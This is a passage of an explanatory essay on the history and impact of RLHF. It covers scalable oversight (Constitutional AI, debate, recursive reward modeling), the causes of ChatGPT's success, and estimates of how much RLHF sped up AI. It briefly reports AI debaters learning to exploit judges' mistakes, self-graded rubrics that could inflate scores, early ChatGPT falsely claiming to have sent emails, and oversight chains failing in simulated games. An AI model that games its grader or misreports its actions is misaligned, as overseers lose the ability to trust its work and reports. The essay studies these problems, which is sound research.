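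Constitutional AI resembles recursive reward modeling in that one trained model helps supervise the next. But in recursive reward modeling, a person judges the output with an AI's help, whereas in Constitutional AI, the AI judges it and people only write the principles and check samples of the result. These checks are informative because most people can tell whether a reply about an everyday topic such as wifi is harmful. The method therefore saves labor on a task that people could already judge, but does not show how to supervise one that they can't.

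According to Bai and colleagues, going further requires a supervising model that keeps pace with the ability of the model it supervises and remains aligned with people's goals. Recursive reward modeling was meant to keep the supervisor aligned by having people check each helper with the aid of the previous one. Constitutional AI does not provide such a chain of checks, and Bai and colleagues warned that automating more of the supervision could obscure how decisions are made.

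AI judges have since become more elaborate. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) reports that many developers now use graders that write a critique before giving a score, and considers these more accurate and easier to interpret than reward models that output only a number. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) uses a language model that reasons before it grades, and its score serves as r(answer) in the RLHF formula. Such AI feedback is meant to reduce reliance on costly human preferences. The written critiques could help people check the grader, provided someone reads them.

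Some systems also write their own grading criteria. Lyu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents*, trained an agent that splits a task and hands the parts to copies of itself. Before a copy starts, the parent writes a rubric of weighted criteria. The total score for finished work is the weighted sum of its scores on those criteria, and unfinished work scores zero.

Rubrics from an untrained model helped little. Training them on the final task reward was risky too, because the same network writes the rubrics and does the work, so the scores could rise without any improvement in the work. The researchers therefore had a program or a separate AI judge check several attempts at the same subtask, and trained the rubrics to rank successes above failures:

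loss = max(0, margin − score of success + score of failure)

With a margin of 0.1, a rubric that scores a success 0.6 and a failure 0.7 has a loss of 0.2. If it scores the success 0.9 instead, the loss is zero. The trained agent beat strong competitors by an average of about 5 points on one text-based benchmark and 13 on another.

This method superficially resembles the tree of helpers that Leike and colleagues proposed in 2018, except that no person judges anything in it. Lyu and colleagues keep the rubrics from drifting by comparing them with independently verifiable outcomes. When no program can check the outcome, the method depends on an AI judge, and who checks that judge remains an open question.

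### Debate and the capability gap

Researchers have tested debate more than any other part of the original plan, with mixed results. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reviews the earlier experiments. Kenton and colleagues found in 2024 that when the judge had all the information the debaters had, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly. Elasky and colleagues found in 2026 that debate helps only when the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

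Other teams have trained models through debate. In 2024, Arnesen and colleagues improved judges' accuracy by having a model debate copies of itself. In 2026, Wells and colleagues raised accuracy on mathematical problems using a weaker AI model as the judge. However, the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's mistakes. Another 2026 experiment provided the first evidence that training through debate leads to less of this exploitation than ordinary AI feedback does. It applied the recursive idea in training, though with AI judges in place of people.

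That substitution may matter, because *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* found that people improved their judgements after a debate and weaker models did not. Each person judged only one debate, so nobody's answers could reflect lessons from an earlier one. If the difference holds generally, experiments with weaker AI judges may underestimate how much debate helps people, and developers who use such judges in training may lose much of its benefit.

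*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reached a more favorable conclusion about AI judges used to reward a stronger model. The two findings are compatible, because a judge could give better rewards on average with a debate than without one, yet seldom abandon a wrong answer it had already chosen. The paper also notes that, besides a trustworthy reward, a safety argument based on debate requires training to explore enough to find the honest strategy and settle on it. Debaters must also be unable to hide errors in arguments so tangled that an opponent can't expose them.

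*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, 2025) comes closest to quantifying the whole chain. It treats oversight as a game between a weaker overseer and a stronger system, and measures how each side's success depends on its general ability. It then calculates what happens when a trusted model oversees a stronger one, which becomes the trusted overseer of the next. Abilities are on an Elo scale, where a 400-point lead means winning about ten games out of eleven.

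At a gap of 400 points, this whole process succeeded 51.7% of the time in debate, 13.5% in the party game Mafia, 10.0% in a game about backdoors in code and 9.4% in a wargame. The rates were lower for stronger systems. These figures are calculations from games between AI models, and better methods could improve them. But the safety argument for recursive reward modeling works like a proof by induction, in which every step has to hold, and even in debate the chain failed about half the time.

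### Whether the next step arrived

OpenAI attempted the recursive step before it released ChatGPT, so a fairer complaint is that nobody completed it. The full step requires a person to judge the work with an AI's help, and a new model to learn from the result.

| Project | Who judges the work | What AI contributes to judging | Did a model train on the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | People | Shortens the text that people judge against | Yes |
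| Saunders and colleagues | People | Points out flaws | No |
| McAleese and colleagues | People | Points out flaws | No |
| Bai and colleagues | AI for harmlessness, people for helpfulness | Gives the verdict on harmlessness | Yes |
| Lyu and colleagues | AI | Writes the criteria and scores the work | Yes |

The book project came closest, but its labelers could not use the original text to correct the AI's mistakes. The two critique projects had people judge the actual work with AI help but did not train a model on those judgements. None of these papers reports that a company trained a released model on human judgements made with AI assistance. McAleese and colleagues noted in 2024 that few long-term studies had examined such tools in production.

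AI judgement spread more readily than assisted human judgement, probably because it is cheaper. It solves the problem of costly feedback, which also concerned the 2017 researchers. But the later steps of the plan were meant to keep human judgement reliable, and an AI grader can reduce the amount of human judgement needed without making the rest more reliable.

RLHF contributed to several of these attempts. Wu and colleagues used the training procedure and many of the labelers from OpenAI's earlier summarization project. OpenAI trained CriticGPT with a pipeline like ChatGPT's, and Constitutional AI started from an assistant trained with RLHF. This supports Christiano's claim that the more ambitious methods needed RLHF, although the 2022 critique models did not use it.

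It is less clear that starting early helped. In the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano wrote that he had expected debate and methods that break up tasks to start working on models the size of Curie, a smaller version of GPT-3. He was off by "about 2 orders of magnitude", meaning the methods needed models roughly a hundred times larger. Consistent with this, Saunders and colleagues found that small models could not improve their answers by criticizing them, and thought models had only recently become large enough to criticize realistic work.

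Christiano said the most compelling argument he knew against the early work having had much impact was that most of the follow-up research did not work well on GPT-3. Safety researchers could therefore have waited for others to develop RLHF and spent the intervening years on approaches suited to smaller models. They would have given up some practical experience, such as learning to manage labelers and train reward models. But starting several years early is worth much less if the methods it was meant to lead to could not work until the end of those years.

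## What ChatGPT's success owed to RLHF

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, and critics of RLHF research trace much of the later rush into AI to that release. Their argument holds only if RLHF was a main cause of ChatGPT's success. Nobody released the same chatbot without RLHF, so the evidence has to come from comparing products that differed in several ways.

### From WebGPT to ChatGPT

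ChatGPT grew out of two OpenAI projects, InstructGPT and WebGPT. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) gave GPT-3 a text-only browser for running searches, following links and quoting passages. The model learned to browse from about 6,000 human demonstrations. People then compared about 21,500 pairs of answers, nearly all to questions from a Reddit forum, and the team trained a reward model on most of these comparisons.

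The team tried two ways of using the reward model. The first was to train the imitation model against it with reinforcement learning, and people preferred the resulting answers to the imitation-only model's 58% of the time. The second needed no further training. The imitation model wrote 64 answers to each question and the reward model picked the best, which people preferred to a single answer from the imitation model 68% of the time. Combining the two brought little benefit, so the team left reinforcement learning out of its best system. More careful tuning of the imitation model had also closed much of the initial gap between imitation and reinforcement learning.

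ChatGPT's immediate ancestor therefore worked best with a reward model but without reinforcement learning. But generating 64 answers to every question would have been expensive for a free service with millions of users, whereas most of the cost of reinforcement learning comes during training.

WebGPT also had to cite the pages it used so that people could check its claims against sources, which is easier than researching each claim from scratch. Nakano and colleagues warned that the model might learn to pick convincing sources instead of representative ones. They suggested debate as one remedy, and considered it a simple case of recursive reward modeling.

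John Schulman, the OpenAI co-founder who led the work on ChatGPT, told Dwarkesh Patel in *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)* that his team made the next version conversational because people want to ask follow-up questions. They built it on GPT-3.5, a successor to GPT-3, and at first it could browse the web. He said the team came to treat browsing as less important because the model already had so much knowledge. In *What just happened?*, Ngo quotes a researcher from the team who called ChatGPT "WebGPT minus the Web". Without the browser, ChatGPT lacked the citations that had helped people judge WebGPT's answers, but it was still trained on human preferences.

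For the supervised stage, human trainers wrote both sides of conversations between a user and an assistant, with suggestions from a model. OpenAI mixed these conversations with InstructGPT's data and then ran several rounds of RLHF, according to its launch post (OpenAI, 2022). ChatGPT differed from earlier models in both its supervised data and its use of RLHF.

### The launch and the reaction

OpenAI presented ChatGPT as a free "research preview". The programmer Simon Willison quotes an account in which employees bet on how many people would use it in the first week. The highest guess was 100,000. OpenAI's president announced a million users within five days.

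ChatGPT grew far faster than its makers had expected, though estimates of its early growth vary widely. Analysts at UBS, using data from the web traffic firm Similarweb, estimated that it had 100 million monthly users in January 2023 and about 13 million visitors a day. Forbes' *THE AI ERA BEGINS RIGHT NOW* (2023), in the magazine's February–March issue, put the number of users at more than 5 million, but Forbes may have made its estimate earlier or counted differently. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced 100 million weekly users in November 2023, as Gergely Orosz reports in *Inside OpenAI*.

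ChatGPT's growth made managers at Google fear that a chatbot in Microsoft's search engine Bing could threaten Google's dominance in search, according to Wikipedia's history of the Bing chatbot. Microsoft signed a multibillion-dollar deal with OpenAI within about three months of ChatGPT's launch (Heaven, 2023, *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*).

Microsoft's interest predated ChatGPT. OpenAI had shared a model more advanced than GPT-3.5 with the company in the summer of 2022, according to the news report *Microsoft: This is how we integrated ChatGPT-style tech into Bing search*. Microsoft said that seeing this model led it to explore adding such abilities to Bing. ChatGPT's success may have sped up that project.

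### Two models from the same family

The closest thing to a controlled comparison is between two GPT-3.5 models that OpenAI sold to programmers. OpenAI trained the older one, text-davinci-002, with supervised learning on human-written examples and on model outputs that labelers had rated 7 out of 7. It trained the newer one, text-davinci-003, with RLHF and released it on November 28, 2022, two days before ChatGPT.

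Because text-davinci-002 also learned from human ratings, the comparison leaves out part of what human feedback contributes. It is closer to a measure of what a reward model and reinforcement learning add to supervised training on good outputs.

OpenAI disclosed these methods in a public index of its models but did not publish the training data. It warned in the index that models generally used the best datasets available at the time, so even two models with the same training method might have learned from different data. OpenAI also did not say how much human labor went into each model. If text-davinci-003 also had better data, the difference between the two models overstates the effect of RLHF.

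In *How Much Better is OpenAI's Newest GPT-3 Model?*, Scale AI compared text-davinci-003 with the older text-davinci-002. Scale supplied OpenAI with human feedback, so it had an interest in the result. The models sorted 250 Yelp reviews into positive, negative and neutral. With four solved examples in the prompt, text-davinci-002 was right 91.6% of the time and text-davinci-003 87.2%, a difference of 11 reviews. Without examples, text-davinci-003 was more than 30% more accurate than text-davinci-002, and about as accurate as text-davinci-002 had been with examples.

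This pattern suggests that the newer model needed less help to do something the older one could already do. That matters little to a programmer who can write a careful prompt, but a great deal to the public, who mostly just type a question.

Text-davinci-003 was also much better than text-davinci-002 at writing poems that rhymed. Its summaries were about 65% longer, and when Scale asked for a single sentence, it wrote 42 words on average, compared with 23 for the older model. The extra text often contained useful information, but some of it was padding. OpenAI said that ChatGPT was often too wordy as well, partly because trainers preferred longer answers that looked more thorough.

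Leike said at the time that text-davinci-003 scored higher on human preference "without being fundamentally more capable" than its base model (The Decoder, *GPT-3.5*, 2022). Christiano, in the discussion under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, called the difference between the two models modest. Neither was a neutral judge, since both had helped develop RLHF and Christiano was defending that work against the charge that it had sped up AI. Scale had a commercial incentive to find the opposite, but its figures still show improvement more in ease of use than in new abilities.

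### A chat page, a stronger model or better training

Many people attribute ChatGPT's success mainly to its interface. Anyone could use it for free on a web page, while the earlier models were aimed at software developers. Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, told the venture capital firm a16z that ChatGPT and the models for developers were "fundamentally the same technology", perhaps with a small difference due to RLHF, but that the public reacted totally differently. Leike similarly told Heaven that the same basic models had been available to developers for almost a year.

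The timing weakens this argument. For most of 2022, the GPT-3.5 model that the public ignored was text-davinci-002, which was not trained with RLHF and had no chat interface. Text-davinci-003 was trained with RLHF, but it came out only two days before ChatGPT, which was too little time to learn whether it would have become popular by itself. The public's indifference before November 2022 could therefore be explained by the lack of RLHF or by the lack of a chat interface.

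ChatGPT's success probably required a stronger underlying model. Schulman told Patel that his team soon found GPT-3.5 quite good at helping with code, which earlier chatbots were not. But greater ability can't explain why interest surged in November, since GPT-3.5 had finished training at the beginning of the year. Schulman also told Heaven that ChatGPT did not differ substantially from the earlier models on standard benchmarks.

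The conversational training data may also have contributed to ChatGPT's success, though discussions of RLHF often overlook it. Liam Fedus, who worked on ChatGPT, said that this data had a big positive effect. Schulman attributes this to labelers having an intuitive sense of how a helpful robot should behave, whereas they struggled with the instruction to complete a text helpfully. Clearer examples and more consistent rankings would improve both supervised training and RLHF.

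Early on, the model would claim to have sent an email or called a car when it could do neither. Schulman recalls that it took only about 30 examples of the model explaining its limits to correct this, and that the correction also applied to abilities the examples did not mention.

RLHF may have mattered more for making the chatbot safe enough to release. Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy at OpenAI, told Heaven that the model "just automatically learned refusal behavior" from training on human preferences. A company might hesitate to offer the public a chatbot that complied with every request. But supervised examples can also teach refusals, and Agarwal did not compare the two methods.

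Patel asked Schulman whether outsiders could have made ChatGPT by fine-tuning OpenAI's models. Schulman thought that with access to GPT-3.5 they could have made something "decently close", but not with a single round of training on human-written answers. Excellent human answers are hard for a model to match because they may be beyond its ability. He would instead have had people edit the model's own outputs, trained it on the edited versions and repeated the process. That would have been difficult, but it could have come "pretty close".

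He also thought that text-davinci-003 with a chat page would have been decently close to ChatGPT, though less accurate about facts and its own limits. Both models were trained with RLHF, but text-davinci-003 lacked most of the work on conversation, so the comparison is better evidence about the value of that work than about RLHF.

Schulman's first answer is the most direct evidence of what a supervised ChatGPT would have been like. He knew the system well and, as a reinforcement learning specialist, had no obvious reason to play down the importance of reinforcement learning. But he was guessing about a product nobody built, and his alternative still relies on people repeatedly correcting a model's outputs. It would have required much of the same experience in managing human feedback, even without a reward model.

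### Sydney

In February 2023, Microsoft launched its Bing chatbot, which users often called by its internal code name, Sydney. It soon became notorious for hostile and erratic replies. Ngo argues in *What just happened?* that Sydney had no RLHF and that its behavior suggests RLHF was important in making ChatGPT pleasant to use.

The claim about Sydney's training began as a guess by the independent writer Gwern Branwen. Simon Willison quotes Branwen's comment in *I've been thinking how Sydney can be so different from ChatGPT* and describes it as speculation. Branwen suggested that Microsoft had licensed an advanced model before OpenAI gave it the RLHF training behind ChatGPT, that OpenAI had refused to share its valuable feedback data, and that Microsoft had rushed Sydney out to beat Google.

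Part of this turned out to be right. Microsoft had begun testing a chatbot based on an early version of GPT-4 in the winter of 2022, according to the encyclopedia entry *Sydney (Microsoft)*. The evidence on whether Microsoft used RLHF is less consistent. Branwen later considered the guess confirmed, and The Wall Street Journal reported that Microsoft had released Sydney without safety training. But an account in The New Yorker, based largely on sources at Microsoft, mentioned RLHF by name. OpenAI told Heaven only that Microsoft had customized the model for search and that it incorporated "advancements from ChatGPT and GPT-3.5", which is too vague to settle the question.

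Sydney's behavior cannot settle the question. Some AI safety researchers had earlier mistaken text-davinci-002 for an RLHF model and blamed RLHF for its repetitiveness, until OpenAI published the index, which showed that the model's training was supervised. Schulman also told Patel that OpenAI's first fine-tuned versions of GPT-4 used the company's full instruction-following method, including reinforcement learning, and still sometimes gave "pretty unhinged outputs". Evidently, an early GPT-4 could misbehave with or without RLHF.

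Poor data could explain much of what went wrong with Sydney. It repeated itself more than text-davinci-002 or the early 2022 version of Google's chatbot LaMDA did, although neither of those had RLHF. Microsoft's training therefore seems to have been worse than good supervised training. Sydney's conversations also included web search results, which gave it unpredictable material to respond to.

Test users in India had also warned Microsoft in November 2022 that Sydney was rude, in almost exactly the way that users elsewhere described after the launch. Microsoft released it despite these complaints, so it may have had problems with testing and haste that no training method would have solved. Even if Sydney had no RLHF, comparing it with ChatGPT would mean comparing hurried supervised training with carefully prepared RLHF.

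### Sparrow and LaMDA

DeepMind built a chatbot called Sparrow in 2022 and fine-tuned it with RLHF. Irving, who had moved there from OpenAI, led the project. Ngo's *What just happened?* quotes Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, as saying he had expected the method to fail because it seemed too easy. He also said that the raw networks were not very compelling to talk to and that "you needed RLHF to build a real chatbot".

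Hassabis had no stake in defending OpenAI's history, and he changed his mind after seeing the results. But he contrasted RLHF with raw networks, which supervised fine-tuning also improves greatly. He may have believed that supervised training would not have been enough, but he did not say so in that remark. DeepMind did not release Sparrow to the public, so there is no way to tell how popular it would have been.

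LaMDA is the opposite case, a chatbot that Google trained for conversation without RLHF. Schulman described it to Patel as something like a base model that specialized in chat. He said it was very good at this, but it mostly took on personas for entertainment and wasn't the kind of system that could help him rewrite code. LaMDA shows that an engaging chatbot was possible without RLHF. It is harder to judge from LaMDA whether a useful assistant was possible, because Google had built it for another purpose and gave few people access.

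The underlying model differed as well. *How Robust is GPT-3.5 to Predecessors?* (2023) compares text-davinci-003 with LaMDA's base model and with FLAN, which Google made by fine-tuning that base model on written instructions, without a reward model. On a reading comprehension test with no solved examples in the prompt, LaMDA's base model scored 22.7, text-davinci-003 scored 78.2 and FLAN scored 80.0. On a harder version in which some questions have no answer, LaMDA's base model scored 11.1, text-davinci-003 scored 76.5 and FLAN scored 44.2.

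On all eight tests in that comparison, supervised training closed at least half of the gap between LaMDA's base model and text-davinci-003. The rest could come from OpenAI's stronger base model, different training data or RLHF. These tests measure reading and classification rather than conversation, but they give little reason to think LaMDA lagged mainly because it lacked a reward model.

### How much to credit to RLHF

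| Product | Trained for conversation? | RLHF? | Free to the general public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-002 | No | No | No |
| text-davinci-003 | No | Yes | No |
| ChatGPT | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sydney | Yes | Disputed | Yes, in stages |
| Sparrow | Yes | Yes | No |
| LaMDA | Yes | No | No, limited access |

A well-made supervised chatbot on a free public page would have been the most informative comparison, and none of these products was one.

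ChatGPT's success also can't be divided into separate shares for each cause. Suppose ChatGPT would have lost 90% of its users without the free chat page and 50% without RLHF. The two losses add up to 140% because many users would have come only if both were present. It makes more sense to ask how popular ChatGPT would have been with the best available substitute for RLHF.

Without RLHF, ChatGPT would probably have been a somewhat worse product. OpenAI's labelers had preferred InstructGPT to the supervised model, and text-davinci-003 was clearly easier to use than its predecessor. These results and Schulman's testimony make it hard to argue either that RLHF contributed nothing or that it was the only important difference between ChatGPT and what came before.

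A small difference in quality can have a large effect on something that spreads by word of mouth. If every ten users bring in twelve more, the tenth wave of newcomers after the first is about six times as large as the first, but if every ten bring in only nine, it is about a third as large. Leike told Heaven that OpenAI did not understand why ChatGPT had spread so quickly, so nobody can rule out that RLHF made the difference.

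The size of the success makes this less likely. In less than the allotted week, ChatGPT reached ten times as many users as the highest guess in the betting pool, so a chatbot with far fewer users would still have astonished the people who built it. A careful supervised version would probably have become a major product too, perhaps after a delay for extra rounds of human editing. On this evidence, RLHF noticeably improved ChatGPT and may have allowed an earlier release, but it does not account for most of ChatGPT's success.

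## Estimates of how far RLHF research sped up AI

Critics of RLHF research worry that it brought powerful AI closer and left less time to make it safe. The most detailed attempt to estimate this effect is a debate between Christiano and Oliver Habryka in early 2023, in the comments under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. Habryka runs LessWrong, the forum where the essay appeared. Both men were guessing, but they stated enough of the assumptions behind their estimates to show where they disagreed.

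### From $10 billion to a number of weeks

Christiano had written that RLHF was "just not that important to the bottom line right now". Habryka found this baffling so soon after ChatGPT's release. He thought ChatGPT had done as much to advance AI as about $10 billion of extra investment, by raising OpenAI's valuation and starting a race between Google and Microsoft. He credited most of that to RLHF.

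Christiano called the figure unreasonable because many other things had shaped investment in AI, such as the existence of OpenAI, the surprising effectiveness of transformers and Microsoft's willingness to spend. He argued that if each of them got credit on this scale, the total would be far more than the variation to be explained. He asked Habryka how much investment there was in total.

Habryka guessed that AI investment for 2023 was $200 billion to $500 billion, with about $100 billion going to startups and other new organizations and the rest spent inside companies such as Google and Microsoft. He supposed that the total varies by about 50% from year to year, and that about half of this variation is due to the success or failure of products. Products would then account for a quarter of the total, or $50 billion to $125 billion. ChatGPT's $10 billion would be 8% to 20% of that, which seemed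 about right to him for the most successful AI product so far.

Christiano had not realized how broadly Habryka was defining AI investment. An extra $10 billion on top of $200 billion to $500 billion is a 2% to 5% increase, which he was "probably happy to agree" to. He also corrected his own objection. The squared effects of many independent causes add up to a quantity's variance, but the effects themselves can add up to much more than its typical variation. If investment typically varies by $100 billion, a hundred independent causes could each move it by $10 billion, because 100 × 10² = 100².

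The dollar figures are uncertain. Another commenter thought they were inflated, because $50 billion would pay for about 55,000 people to work on AI at one company for a year, assuming $300,000 per person and twice that for equipment. Such companies had only 100,000 to 200,000 employees in total. The commenter guessed that the major companies together would spend about $50 billion. Adding Habryka's $100 billion for startups gives $150 billion, of which $10 billion is nearly 7%. But Habryka had defended the $10 billion as a plausible share of a larger total, so accepting the smaller total is probably a reason to lower the $10 billion too.

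Christiano guessed that 2% to 5% more investment would bring artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities) forward by one to two weeks, or by less than a week if the increase lasted only a year. He gave no formula, but said the effect depends on how fast investment was already growing, how quickly returns diminish and how much skilled people matter.

In a simple model, a permanent 2% to 5% increase in investment brings every later level of spending forward by the time investment would otherwise take to grow by that much. That is between about a week and a half and just under four weeks if investment doubles every year, and about 5 to 11 weeks if it grows by only 25% a year. AGI would come forward by less, because it also depends on people and ideas. Neither Christiano nor Habryka stated a growth rate, although it could change the answer by a factor of three.

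### Why Habryka's answer was larger

Habryka's estimate was 8 to 16 weeks, about eight times Christiano's. He accepted the same 2% to 5%, so the difference comes from the effect he expected the money to have.

Most of the gap arises because Habryka expected much of the money to go directly into building AGI. He guessed that it would therefore speed up AGI three to five times as much as other AI investment. Multiplying Christiano's one to two weeks by three to five gives 3 to 10 weeks. The remaining factor of about two has to come from Habryka's other reasons. He saw a small chance that ChatGPT had made a huge difference to the race between companies, and he expected the extra investment to attract more. He did not present his estimate as a calculation, so this breakdown is a reconstruction.

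The multiplier of three to five fits another of Habryka's guesses, that a dollar spent on AGI research speeds up AGI ten times as much as a dollar spent on applications. If all the money that ChatGPT attracted went to AGI research, each dollar would speed up AGI five times as much as the average AI dollar when AGI research made up 11% of all AI investment, and three times as much when it made up 26%. If some of the money went to applications instead, the multiplier would be lower. Habryka said he was hugely uncertain about the figure of ten, and the rest of this step depends on it.

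Later events are consistent with his expectation that investment would attract more investment. In *What just happened?*, Ngo cites figures showing that AI investment accounted for 39% of real US economic growth in the first nine months of 2025, and that five technology companies were spending more on capital than the whole world invested in oil and natural gas production. But these figures do not show how much of the boom ChatGPT caused, since investors were also reacting to the models that came after it.

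Christiano thought ChatGPT had mainly revealed a gap between what language models could do and what people believed they could do, and that this gap would have closed anyway, probably when OpenAI released GPT-4. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, three and a half months after ChatGPT. If he was right, ChatGPT brought investment forward more than it created new investment. Starting to invest an extra $10 billion a year three and a half months early adds only about $3 billion in total.

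Christiano's and Habryka's estimates were also closer than their headline figures suggest. Christiano's one to two weeks covered only the increase in investment. When he considered everything he could think of, he estimated that AGI would have come one to four weeks later if OpenAI had never released ChatGPT. The top of that range is half the bottom of Habryka's. However, Habryka raised his estimate of ChatGPT's impact by 50% when UBS estimated that it had reached 100 million monthly users, because he had not expected such rapid growth.

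Both thought that an estimate in weeks might miss the most important effect, the arrival of more competitors. Habryka considered Google and Microsoft less careful than the labs already trying to build AGI, and he thought regulation would be much harder once both were racing. Another commenter disagreed, saying that large companies often support regulation because it burdens smaller rivals more. A sudden wave of impressive products might also make the public more willing to regulate AI. Nobody in the exchange quantified these effects, so none of the estimates fully include them.

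### The shares of ChatGPT, RLHF and Christiano

The estimates of 1 to 4 weeks and 8 to 16 weeks are for ChatGPT as a whole, so they are upper limits on what RLHF contributed through ChatGPT. Christiano's own contribution is smaller still.

| | Christiano | Habryka |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in AI investment due to ChatGPT | 2–5% | 2–5%, before he raised his estimate |
| Effect of that money compared with other AI investment | No adjustment | 3–5 times as large |
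| How much sooner AGI arrives because of ChatGPT | 1–4 weeks | 8–16 weeks |
| RLHF's share of ChatGPT's effect | Small | At least half |
| How much sooner AGI arrives because of RLHF in ChatGPT | No figure given | At least 4–8 weeks (implied) |
| How much sooner AGI arrives because of Christiano's work, 2017–2020 | A few days | No figure given |

Christiano thought ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained it by supervised learning on good dialogues. The product comparisons suggest that he put RLHF's share of that effect too low and Habryka put it too high. If the share was a quarter, Christiano's estimate of ChatGPT's effect implies that RLHF brought AGI forward by two to seven days, and Habryka's implies two to four weeks.

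Christiano estimated his own effect in a footnote that he added to *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* long after publishing it. He would "wildly guess" that his work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 put him among the 100 people who did most to speed up AI, but not among the top ten. He guessed that he had sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent during those years and brought powerful AI forward by a few days. The two guesses are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is a little over four days.

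This figure doesn't isolate the effect of RLHF, because it includes Christiano's work on training early language models, and it doesn't cover the whole research program, because it leaves out everyone else who worked on RLHF. He thought the best argument that safety researchers had done harm was about their role in training language models and had little to do with RLHF.

A commenter under *What just happened?* considered this wider role and estimated that the safety community sped up AI by at most 24 to 48 months in total, but did not show how they reached that limit. The estimate covers everything safety-minded people did to advance AI, including scaling up language models, so it cannot be compared directly with estimates of a few days or weeks for RLHF.

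### Whether others would have developed RLHF

RLHF researchers sped up AI only to the extent that others would have developed the method later or not at all. Christiano called this "a huge correction term" missing from Habryka's $10 billion estimate. He was confident that someone would have developed RLHF eventually.

Researchers had been training systems on human ratings and rankings for years before 2017, so someone would probably have applied the idea to large neural networks eventually. The earlier work is weaker evidence about when this would have happened, because many machine learning researchers still considered the idea impractical after all that time.

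Other groups were also teaching language models to follow instructions. Google's FLAN and the T0 collection already existed when OpenAI tested InstructGPT against models trained on them, which shows that developers did not need RLHF's inventors to see the value of a model that does what users ask. But FLAN had no reward model, and models trained on either collection did poorly on the requests that OpenAI's customers made. Instruction tuning is therefore good evidence that someone else would have built a usable assistant, but only indirect evidence that they would have used RLHF.

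Christiano's main example of a likely substitute was Schulman, a reinforcement learning specialist who had turned to language models after GPT-3's success. He thought Schulman would "pretty obviously" have developed RLHF or something just as good. Habryka objected that Schulman also cared about safety and might not have worked on RLHF if someone had argued forcefully that it would speed up commercial AI. Christiano doubted this, saying that Schulman wanted to make useful things.

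Habryka also pointed out that no other laboratory focused on making AI more capable set up its own RLHF pipeline between the releases of GPT-3 and ChatGPT. He excluded Anthropic because many of its staff came from OpenAI. He gave the interval as a year and a half, but it was closer to two and a half years, which slightly strengthens his point. He said he would be more impressed by RLHF teams that did not owe their existence to Christiano or his colleagues.

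DeepMind's Sparrow does not meet that standard either, since Irving had worked on RLHF at OpenAI before leading the project. Ngo makes this a central point in *What just happened?*. He expects that ChatGPT's developers told themselves someone else would release such a product if they didn't, when the group most likely to do so was also made up of researchers who were nominally motivated by safety and were making the same excuse. He calls this "a colossal coordination failure".

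Whether others would have done the work anyway depends on which researchers are assumed to have stayed out of it. If only Christiano had not worked on RLHF, Irving or Schulman might have built it for language models with little delay. But if every safety-minded researcher had refused, nobody with the same experience would have been ready to take over. Christiano's estimate of a few days for his own contribution is therefore compatible with a much larger effect for the group.

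The lack of independent RLHF teams is still ambiguous evidence. OpenAI and DeepMind had been publishing their methods since 2017, so rivals had little reason to reinvent them and could wait until they became valuable. Christiano said his team had worked on RLHF before it mattered commercially, and others would have done so once it did. He also noted that models improved significantly between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, so there may have been little commercial reason to build an RLHF pipeline for much of the period Habryka described.

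Christiano thought that if companies had never adopted RLHF, the most likely reason would be that cruder methods worked just as well, rather than that nobody tried it. In that case RLHF research would have sped up products very little. The research would have been harmful if RLHF was much better than the alternatives and competitors would have needed a long time to build it. Building Sparrow took a team with an experienced leader, which suggests that the delay would have been more than a few weeks, but nobody in the exchange estimated how long.

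### If RLHF was inevitable

Another commenter under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* argued that if other people would have developed RLHF anyway, Christiano's work made no difference and deserves no credit for helping safety, and if they would not have, it was harmful because it made AI more capable. Habryka similarly found it odd to defend the work as inevitable, because he recalled that people who worked on RLHF used to say it might not happen without them.

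Christiano answered that "doing things sooner and in a different way matters". By the commenter's reasoning, he argued, scaling up language models would also have no effect on when AGI arrives, because someone would have done that eventually too. He thought that in most of science and engineering, the main effect anyone has is to make things happen sooner. He also rejected the other half of the dilemma, because a method with some harmful effects is harmful overall only if they outweigh its benefits.

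Christiano used "in a different way" to mean that companies might otherwise have settled on cruder methods that didn't let developers change what they were rewarding. With RLHF, developers could adjust the reward function, and later methods such as debate could build on it.

His answer resolves the dilemma as stated. But if safety researchers got RLHF two years early, so did everyone who wanted to build a product with it, and he has to count the harms of that early start along with the benefits.

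The harms and benefits of starting RLHF research early need not be equal, but both depended on better models. A company could make little money from RLHF in 2019 because language models were still weak. By the time models were good enough for a popular chatbot, other developers might have needed only months to catch up. The follow-up safety research also required better models, so the delay reduces both the commercial harm of starting early and the value of the head start for safety.

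Christiano offered a more general reason to expect the harm to be small. Safety researchers were a small fraction of the people working on AI, they were not trying to speed it up efficiently, and adding people to a field brings diminishing returns. Their accidental contribution should therefore be a small part of total progress. The commenter objected that making AI more capable is far easier than making it safe. Christiano replied that this difference would make capability researchers more productive too, so it would not increase safety researchers' share of progress.

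Christiano's argument from averages is a reasonable starting point, but averages can mislead when a few projects matter far more than the rest. He accepted that the details of a particular case could overturn it. ChatGPT is an obvious candidate, because a small team built it and its release changed how several of the world's largest companies spent their money.

### The overhang argument

Christiano also doubted that slowing AI down by avoiding RLHF would have been worth much. He argued that the delay would create an overhang, or unused potential that could later be exploited quickly. People would underestimate AI systems for longer, so progress would be slower at first, then faster and more abrupt once they realized their mistake. He applied the same argument to investment, saying he would much rather have the training runs for transformative AI cost $10 billion than $1 billion. A developer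 already spending $10 billion has less room to scale up suddenly.

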